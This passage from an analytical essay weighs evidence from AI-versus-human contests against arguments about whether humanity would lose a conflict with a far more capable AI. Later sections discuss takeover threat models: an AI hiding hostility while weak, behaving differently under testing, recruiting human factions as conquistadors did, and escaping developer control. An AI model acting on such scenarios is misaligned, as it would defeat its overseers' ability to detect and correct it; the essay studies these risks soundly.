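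Unusual conditions, such as very short time limits, can make a one-sided contest less predictable. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match between an early version of Leela and a grandmaster known for very fast play. Tang scored 4 points in 44 games, with six draws and one win. In the game he won, each side had 15 seconds in total, and Leela lost its queen to a simple tactic. It had spent less than a tenth of a second on the move, too little time to check its network's first suggestion. The organisers estimated that a quarter of a second would have prevented the mistake.

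### Poker and Dota 2

Luck makes it harder to tell who is better at poker. In 2015 four professionals finished ahead of Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, but even after 80,000 hands the margin was too small to rule out chance. Its successor Libratus beat four professionals in 2017 over 120,000 hands, by a margin that luck could not plausibly explain. Dharna and colleagues note that Libratus made much larger bets than good players considered sensible.

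In August 2018, the AI program OpenAI Five lost to two human teams at a professional tournament for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Commentators thought it fought well in skirmishes but planned poorly over a whole game. OpenAI had also changed a rule about the delivery of supplies since the program's previous public match, earlier that month.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions 2–0, with both sides limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let anyone play against it for four days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. Human teams had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, so its win rate in completed games was 99.0 per cent.

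Only 29 of the 3,193 human teams won a game. Together they won 42, and one team reportedly won ten in a row. If every team had a 1 per cent chance in each game, a streak like that would practically never happen, so the team had presumably found a method that worked. The overall win rate doesn't show such differences between opponents, just as KataGo's rating didn't.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. They asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, randomly assigned them to a text chat with a human or an AI system, and then asked them to rate it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders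 moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

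(The last row uses only the experiment in which the coached debaters took part, while the others pool several experiments.)

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After the coaching, they made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

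Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI system wrote 294 words almost instantly. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, which also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A forecast about text chats should count the AI's speed as part of its capability. For a spoken debate, where nobody can deliver 300 words at once, the result under those limits may be a better guide.

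None of the individual humans reliably did better than the AI average, but the result of a single conversation is much less certain. AI persuaded 48 per cent of the people who had initially opposed the proposal, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Suppose that AI and a human with a 30 per cent success rate each talk to one such person. Only the human succeeds in about 16 per cent of these pairs, and only the AI in about 34 per cent, so the human wins roughly a third of the pairs in which just one of them succeeds.

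In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor AI had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

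These experiments compare two persuaders working separately. Debaters train to answer an opponent in front of the person being persuaded, but here they could not answer the AI system that way.

### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run a series of tournaments between AI bots and ten professional forecasters with strong records. It hid the professionals' predictions so that the bots couldn't copy them, then compared a team of the ten best bots with the team of professionals on the same questions. In the spring of 2026 there were 99 questions, on subjects from company filings to elections. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

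| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results are too close to show which side is better. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer's would arise by chance more than 90 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

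In the spring scores, the professionals did better than the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, which brought the averages close together.

On 5 September 2026, an AI for the first time won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup does not necessarily attract the best human forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies compares such results to exhibition matches, meaning that they are weaker evidence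 than the tournaments against professionals, which the bots have yet to win.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting studies. The human predictions date from 2024, however, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions, and it accepts that these estimates become less reliable with time.

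Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although teams usually do better than individuals. It also pointed out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so the model may have done little more than copy them. These are fair criticisms of the benchmark. But Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead in the Metaculus tournaments, which the 2026 results no longer support.

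### Programming and mathematics

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Tokyo, bring together 12 of the world's best competitive programmers. In 2025, an OpenAI model led for most of a ten-hour contest to find the best approximate solution to an open-ended problem. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it and won.

A year later the organisers chose a problem meant to suit humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI's system won so clearly that Dębiak guessed people would need at least a few more days to match its score. It also won the division for problems with exact solutions, which OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives the scores as 8,300 points for the system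 and 4,300 for the best human. The system had no internet access and solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved.

By then, a program from the Japanese company Sakana AI had won a less select contest. It finished ahead of 804 people in a four-hour AtCoder event and cost about $1,300 to run, according to *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026).

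Progress was just as fast at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The Decoder notes that an OpenAI system ranked in the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, when five of 330 humans finished ahead of it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a different system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, against 498.27 for the best human. The system's developers ran the test themselves, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions.

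The International Mathematical Olympiad can no longer measure the gap between the best AI systems and the best human contestants, because a system that improves further still can't score above the maximum of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores for their systems in 2026, and that seven of the 666 human contestants also earned perfect scores.

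### Drone racing and reliability over long tasks

Small mistakes have more severe consequences in physical contests. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported races between their autonomous drone, Swift, and three human champions. Each race was three laps of a course with seven gates. Swift set the fastest time but won only 15 of the 25 races. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting a gate, four from colliding with its opponent, and two from being slower.

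Swift crashed into a gate in four of its 25 races, so it avoided gate crashes in 84 per cent of them. Each race has 21 gates, which implies a success rate of about 99.2 per cent per gate (0.992^21 ≈ 0.84). A failure rate below 1 per cent at each gate was therefore enough to lose Swift about one race in six. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knock-out competition in Abu Dhabi, but a knock-out has too few races to show how reliable the drone was.

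The same arithmetic applies to any task in which one mistake ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step task only 37 per cent of the time. To complete it 95 per cent of the time, the system would have to get each step right 99.95 per cent of the time. A system can therefore do better than people on almost every step and still usually fail at the whole task.

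The formula underestimates success on tasks that allow corrections. A system that errs on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes is effectively 99.9 per cent reliable per step, and completes 100 steps 90 per cent of the time. OpenAI's system at AtCoder solved one problem after several failed attempts over about three hours.

People make mistakes too. A person who gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without error only 13 per cent of the time, so a machine with a 37 per cent chance of completing the same task would still be the favourite. Unreliability hurts the more capable side mainly when its task is longer or more fragile than its opponent's.

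METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how their reliability falls as tasks get longer, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes.

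If mistakes came at a constant rate, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, or 93 minutes here. The measured figure is much lower, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and the model fails at some short ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, had a shorter 50 per cent horizon (2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly longer 80 per cent horizon (32 minutes), so which model looks more capable depends on how much reliability the task requires.

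Both figures are now old. In May 2026 METR put the 50 per cent horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Most of those tasks involve software and have a clear test of success, so the horizons may not apply to work where success is harder to judge.

### Conditions that the organisers fixed

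In each of these contests, someone other than the competitors had decided what counted as winning. Even an open-ended programming problem has a scoring formula. Questions in forecasting contests are mostly about whether an event will happen, while a government usually wants to know what would happen if it chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there believed that the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

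The organisers also gave both sides the same starting position, so the results can't show how much extra money, equipment or people it would take to make up for lower skill. Odds chess measures how many extra pieces it takes, but only for chess.

Most of the humans competed alone or in small teams and could not join with everyone else who wanted the machine to lose. Few of the contests rewarded making and breaking alliances. One exception was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who did not know it was a program, and scored more than twice the human average. But each player competed separately, and the other six had no particular reason to unite against Cicero.

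People and AI systems can also work together. Hindustan Times notes that human forecasters already use AI for much of their research, so a contest between a person without AI and an AI without people may not resemble competition between real organisations.

Finally, no contestant could change the rules during play or quit without losing. The people in the persuasion experiments had agreed to take part, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere and that platforms can use identity checks to keep an AI system from reaching the people it is meant to persuade.

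## Whether the reasoning applies to humanity and a far more capable AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it is easy to predict who would win a conflict between humanity and a far more capable AI, even though it would have no organisers, no agreed starting position and perhaps no rematch. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a chapter called "We'd Lose". On the book's website, they extend the Stockfish example to AI that acts in the real world. They write that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the one easy prediction about superhuman AI.

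In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The AI and humanity have conflicting aims.
2. The AI is far more capable at whatever decides such a conflict.
3. The world rewards that capability without a low ceiling.
4. Human resources do not make up the difference.
5. Humans do not find a decisive weakness in the AI in time.

Therefore, humanity predictably loses.

The conflict between humanity's aims and the AI's is an assumption here. Whether such a conflict arises depends on how people train AI systems and what those systems come to want, which is a separate subject from who would win.

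Kasparov's chess rating summarises games he had already played, but no AI has a record of fighting humanity. To forecast the winner, one therefore has to name skills that people can test separately, such as writing software, designing drugs, persuading people and planning, and then argue that a system with a large enough lead in them would win. If we define a superintelligence as a system that gets what it wants whatever anyone does to stop it, humanity would certainly lose to one, but we would learn nothing about any machine that a company might build.

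### Intelligence and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the relevant gap is in power, not intelligence. By power they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Barak and Edelman make the same point in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, where they note that Newton was not necessarily cleverer than Archimedes but lived later and could build on more of other people's work.

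These examples show that power can grow enormously while intelligence stays the same, but not what would happen if intelligence grew too. An AI also wouldn't have to start where Archimedes did. One reader of titotal's chess essay pointed out that such a system has already taken in nearly all the world's written information. At first it lacks the physical part of human power, such as factories, armies and power stations.

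Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe a chain in which rising capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They want to prevent the first step by giving each system access only to what its task requires, auditing it, monitoring it while it runs, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. They think a capable AI need not become powerful, which is different from predicting that humanity would beat an AI that was already very powerful. They also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

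But capability helps a system gain power, so the two are hard to separate in practice. A system that is good at finding flaws in software is also good at finding flaws in its own access controls. How well those controls hold is a factual question, and depends partly on whether companies and governments use them. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which limits how far it applies to a conflict.

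They also object that nobody can place different species on a single scale of intelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies with a 2017 parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses similar reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. There is no clear answer to whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or to whether one should compare height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew.

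The parody answers the complaint about definitions well, but it also shows how much the argument depends on an extreme gap. If an AI is somewhat better than people at most things and worse at a few, which side counts as more capable can depend on how capability is measured.

### Humans with AI of their own

Narayanan and Kapoor's more serious objection is that the human side will have AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Barak and Edelman develop this by distinguishing short-term from long-term AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term AI devises strategies whose benefits take years to appear, and nobody can judge these with confidence until someone has carried them out. In their view, the contest that matters is between long-term AI and humans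 assisted by short-term AI. They compare it to a contest between two firms, one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI.

They argue that humanity would lose control in such a contest only if long-term AI were far more useful than short-term AI in several important fields. Otherwise, people could get most of the benefits of advanced AI, including better defences against hacking, from systems with no long-term goals of their own.

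Chess counts against this view. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and engines consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also learned chess. They presume that the human on such a team would now be unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but attribute it to speed, which they think matters little in most real work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest.

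Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they thought humans were already close to the limit of what is possible. The first prediction has held so far, but the bots' deficit against Metaculus's professional forecasters shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. The next few tournaments should show whether the bots pull ahead. The second prediction is still largely untested. AI raised charitable donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind because people often give to charity voluntarily.

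An AI can be compared with people alone or with people and their machines, and more data on unaided humans won't settle which comparison to use. The second is more realistic if many systems of similar strength exist and most of them do what people ask. It is less useful if one system is far ahead of the rest, or if the systems on the human side share the aims that made the opposing AI dangerous.

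### Winning in spite of blind spots

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* shows why the simple mistakes people often cite against claims about superhuman AI may not matter. In one position, White has extra pieces but can't get through a wall of blocked pawns, so Black can move the king back and forth forever. A person who has just learned the rules can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game.

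Leela makes the same mistake. A reader of the essay says it would not be very hard to fix in Stockfish, but the developers keep a change only if it passes tests in games between versions. Positions like this are, the reader says, too rare to make the extra code worthwhile. Stockfish still beats every human. The essay argues by analogy that an AI could take over the world even if it failed at some puzzles that people find easy.

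This is correct but incomplete. A stronger side's weakness protects the weaker side only if the weaker side can create the situation that exposes it, and that situation can decide the contest. The trap that beat KataGo met both conditions, while blocked positions rarely arise against Stockfish and give the defender only a draw. But a draw could matter more to humanity than to a chess player. If surviving with some independence counts as success, humans need only something like a draw, and Pablo Restrepo's games against Leela suggest that a weak player can sometimes get one by closing the position.

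### What chaos puts out of reach

Even an enormous lead in intelligence is of little use for a task that nobody can do well. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that there can be little room to improve on human performance for two opposite reasons. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them perfectly. Others are so hard that even unlimited intelligence would not help much. Their examples of these hard tasks involve chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

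Heninger's calculation for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible. Each disk has radius R and is at least a distance L from the others. If the ball's path passes the centre of a disk at a distance b, the ball hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and turns through an angle of 2θ.

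Now shift the path sideways by a tiny amount d. The angle θ changes by d/(R cos θ), and the ball's new direction changes by twice that. By the time the ball has travelled a distance L to the next disk, the shift has grown to 2Ld/(R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least 2L/R, and after N bounces

uncertainty ≥ (2L/R)^N × initial uncertainty

If the disks have a radius of 2 centimetres and are 5 centimetres apart, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by 5. If the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Knowing the starting position more precisely wouldn't help much, because quantum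 mechanics makes the velocity less certain as the position becomes more certain.

The formula also shows that extra precision helps little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a million times more precision adds about nine more.

Weather behaves similarly, and detailed simulations predict it less well than historical averages do beyond about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how far the whole brain does. If it does, an AI would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person by choosing what to say.

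Heninger gives the best reason not to conclude too much from the pinball table, which is that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, so the ball spends little time among the disks. Catching the ball also lets the player aim again before the uncertainty compounds. If the uncertainty grows fivefold with each bounce but the player can stop the ball and aim again after every bounce, it never grows more than fivefold. Similarly, the passenger who trusts his friend to reach the airport is relying on the friend to choose another road if one is closed.

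So a capable agent can often steer through the predictable parts of a situation and correct its course as it goes. It may not need to predict individuals either. An AI that talks to a million people can work with the average response, and Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact behaviour is not. (In some systems, the statistics themselves change unpredictably.)

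Chaos still matters to the forecast because it affects both sides. Skill counts for little among the disks, so a weaker side should want to force the contest into that part of the pinball table. Everyone in this dispute can accept Heninger's arithmetic, but they disagree about whether a conflict with an AI would be more like play among the disks or at the flippers. General arguments about chaos can't answer that without showing which steps an AI needs to take and whether they depend on anything unpredictable.

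### Physical limits and familiar methods

One objection is that an AI would also have to obey the laws of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares answer it in "We'd Lose", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* develops the objection with AlphaZero as the example. AlphaZero would almost certainly beat all the world's grandmasters working together, yet it rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts can follow most of its moves. It also lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish. By analogy, a superintelligent AI would still need energy from the Sun, the Earth or the Moon, and would probably do what people do, only better and faster.

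This is more reassuring about whether a far more capable AI's methods would seem like magic than about whether it would win. AlphaZero controls the centre and protects its king, as its opponents do, and still beats them. A commenter added that skill soon stops mattering in tic-tac-toe, matters much more in chess, and perhaps matters still more in Go, which has more possible strategies. If this trend continues, the real world should reward skill more than any board game. But three games are very few to draw a trend from, and the real world has more luck than any of them, as well as more strategies.

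### Whether long plans reward intelligence

Barak and Edelman expect the returns to intelligence to diminish as plans get longer. A sophisticated forecast is much better than a simple rule over a few days, but so much can happen over several years that both do about equally badly. They therefore expect AI to be much better than people at engineering but to have little or no advantage as a chief executive. Strategies that depend on many branching moves and countermoves work in chess, but the real world is too disorderly for them.

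They support this with Swedish army test scores for men in various occupations, given here as standard deviations above the average.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 |
| Mayors | +0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 |

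The average head of a large company scored higher than about 80 per cent of men. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1 per cent. But in the same figures, chief executives' scores rise with company size, which suggests that the skill has some value in running a company. The table also has no data on minds outside the human range.

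Long plans are harder to learn as well as harder to make. Suppose a system learns only from whether a task succeeds at the end, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. Only about one in 200 attempts at a 50-step task will succeed (0.9^50), so the system has little to learn from. AlphaZero overcame this by playing a vast number of practice games, but nobody can return the real world to an earlier state and try again.

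One reader replied that an AI needs only one long plan that works, so a general tendency for such plans to fail does not rule out a takeover. But an AI that tries several bad plans may reveal itself before it finds a good one. It seems more important that a takeover might not need an elaborate plan. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any purpose, and an agent can gather them in short steps, checking its progress along the way. Barak and Edelman doubt that training on short tasks would reliably produce a system with such a long-term aim, but that is an objection to the assumption that the AI's aims conflict with humanity's, not to its chances of success if they do.

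Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a prominent example of what AI could do. METR has since measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is a great advance but still less than 1 per cent of a person's working year. Nobody has data yet on how well AI can plan over several years.

### Human resources against a rogue AI

titotal wrote his chess essay partly in reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought there was no point in discussing the details because the amateur can't expect to win. titotal's answer was that an amateur can win with an extra queen, and that humanity's lead in resources might be far larger than that. All the world's armies could oppose an AI that still depended on people for its electricity and its servers. It is hard, he remarks, to outthink a missile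 flying towards your data centre at 800 kilometres an hour. He adds that people might also have help from an AI that was less intelligent than the rogue one but easier to control.

Engines trained for odds games later made an extra queen a much smaller advantage, but titotal's readers mostly disputed a different assumption, that humans would get to use their lead. One wrote that recognising a deceptive AI is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a hostile system would not reveal itself while it was weak. Another thought the AI might be the one launching the missile, too quickly for people to think.

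Given these objections, the result depends heavily on when people discover the threat. Suppose humanity has a 95 per cent chance of winning if it finds out while the AI still needs human power stations, and a 5 per cent chance if it finds out later. If the chance of early discovery is 50 per cent, humanity's overall chance of winning is also 50 per cent, but if the chance of early discovery is only 10 per cent, humanity's overall chance falls to 14 per cent.

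Hiding would not be easy for an AI, though. To avoid suspicion, it would have to keep behaving like an obedient tool, which limits what it can collect. Its developers can also record what it does and use other systems to check the records. The odds experiments cannot show whether people would notice such a system in time.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, argues from history that a side can win with almost none of the resources. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he objects to a simple model of military takeovers in which nobody can take over a region without being stronger than everyone else in it combined.

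Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had conquered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, by 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. The third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. According to *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he usually had about a thousand European soldiers and was heavily outnumbered, but had completed his plan by 1513. (This is a little generous. He took Goa and Malacca but failed to capture Aden in 1513, and did not secure Hormuz until 1515.)

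Kokotajlo does not think that technology explains all of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the invaders also had better strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had experience of conquest, while their opponents had never faced such invaders. If he is right, an AI would need only a moderate advantage in equipment and cunning to take over, not godlike technology.

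The main objection is that the Spanish conquests owed much to disease. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Spaniards fled the city and before they returned to besiege it. Kokotajlo answers that disease played no such role in Afonso's conquests, and that it can't have reduced Native American strength by more than about 90 per cent. On that assumption, a force that seemed to face odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have faced 1,000 to 1. A critic might reply that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by 99.9 per cent or more, which would leave odds of 10 to 1 at most. Historians would have to establish how many people had died by the time of the decisive battles, but most of the population collapse in Mexico came in the decades after the conquest.

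Kokotajlo tested his own view by publishing predictions with probabilities, in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, before reading further. He expected to find that disease had mattered in Peru mostly by reducing the number of soldiers and starting a civil war, and that guns had mattered less than steel armour and horses. After reading several histories, he said his overall opinion had not changed. Publishing predictions first made this a better test than reading without them, though he judged the result himself.

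The conquerors' reliance on local allies is a bigger problem for the comparison. By Kokotajlo's account, 98 per cent of Cortés's army was native. The Spaniards joined and led a coalition of the empire's enemies, who had their own reasons to fight. Robert Clive's victory for the East India Company at Plassey in 1757 likewise depended on a deal with a commander on the other side.

Kokotajlo treats this as support for his argument. He suggests that an AI might win in the same way, by advising one group of humans against another until the AI was in charge. His reply is fair, and it weakens any forecast based only on adding up everything humanity owns. But the AI would then need many people to help it, and they might refuse if they understood where this was leading. The Aztecs' enemies had never seen what followed a Spanish victory, but Japan knew in the 1850s what Western powers had done elsewhere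 in Asia, and it modernised and kept its independence despite its weaker technology.

Kokotajlo argues that three such conquests from one small region in one short period cannot be luck, but other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico alive. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes defeat an empire, but not how often. The comparison between an AI and Cortés is also open to question. His soldiers could live off the land and nobody could switch them off, but they could not copy themselves.

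### Whether humans would get to practise

The attackers that beat KataGo played an enormous number of games against a frozen copy and could lose without consequence. AI developers are in almost the same position before any conflict, because they have the system on their own computers and can run it repeatedly from the same starting point. Nobody has ever had this kind of access to a human enemy. With it, people might find a decisive weakness even in a much more capable system.

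Such tests only show how a system behaves while people are testing it. KataGo played the same way whether or not a game counted, but a system that could tell a test from a real opportunity might hide the behaviour that mattered. Even many tests would then reveal little about the real event. The weakness also has to remain until someone needs it, and KataGo's developers could block a known attack fairly easily.

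Practice becomes much harder once the system escapes its developers' control, because it may keep learning and a failed attempt may be the last. Steven Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with a spacecraft landing. A failed landing wastes a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but engineers can try again. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a failure to control a superintelligence could kill everyone.

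People can practise on earlier and weaker systems, which should help somewhat, since Kellin Pelrine could also use the trap that worked on KataGo against other Go programs. But beating each new defence against the trap took a newly trained attacker, so a method that worked on an earlier AI might still fail on a later one.

An AI may also get more practice against people than they get against it. AI Futures Project notes that ChatGPT alone has a few hundred million conversations a day. If a later system could learn efficiently from that many conversations, it would be studying an opponent that changes slowly.

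### Moderate and extreme gaps

How much each premise matters depends on the size of the gap, so the premises are not independent yes-or-no questions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we could measure both the AI's lead in skill and humanity's advantage in resources in Elo points. Nobody knows how much humanity's advantage is worth, so this example treats every value from 0 to 2,000 points as equally likely. The last column of the table averages the Elo formula over that range.

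| AI's lead in skill | AI's chance if both sides have equal resources | AI's chance if humanity's advantage is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 500 points | 95% | 25% |
| 1,000 points | 99.7% | 50% |
| 2,000 points | 99.999% | 94% |
| 3,000 points | almost 100% | 99.97% |

With a 500-point lead, the AI would win almost every contest like the AtCoder finals, where both sides start level, but it would be the underdog in the conflict as a whole. At that gap, the outcome depends heavily on how much resources are worth, whether people notice the threat early and how much help they have from other AI. At 3,000 points, almost nothing that people could plausibly have in reserve would change the result. Even then, a forecast should be well below 99.97 per cent, because the chance that the whole model is wrong is surely larger than three in 10,000.

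A low ceiling would change the table by limiting the AI's lead. If the world's unpredictability kept any agent from getting more than 1,000 points ahead of humanity, the AI's chance of winning would not rise above 50 per cent, however much more intelligent it became. So the claims about ceilings and resources have to be judged together. A ceiling far above the value of humanity's resources would make no practical difference, one close to that value would leave the contest roughly even, and only one well below it would make humanity the clear favourite.

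Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a strong case if the gap is like the one between a club player and Stockfish and the world rewards skill nearly as fully as chess does. Many critics accept this or do not dispute it. They argue that the gap will be smaller, or that people will be on both sides of it. Barak and Edelman expect the cost of computing power to limit how far an AI could improve itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected a cycle of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and produce systems so capable that calculations about what AI cannot do would no longer matter. In May 2026, Thompson still treated whether AI is a normal technology as the fundamental question in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*.

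For a moderate gap, the records of war are a better guide than chess ratings. In the unequal wars Arreguín-Toft studied, the stronger side won 71 per cent of the time, and even that figure comes from opponents who shared the same kind of body, needed the same food and could eventually make peace. A forecaster who expects an AI to be only somewhat more capable than the people and machines opposing it might reasonably judge either side more likely to win, but has no basis for calling the result predictable. Even if humanity is more likely to win, the danger could be serious, because most people would find a 25 per cent chance of losing control intolerable.
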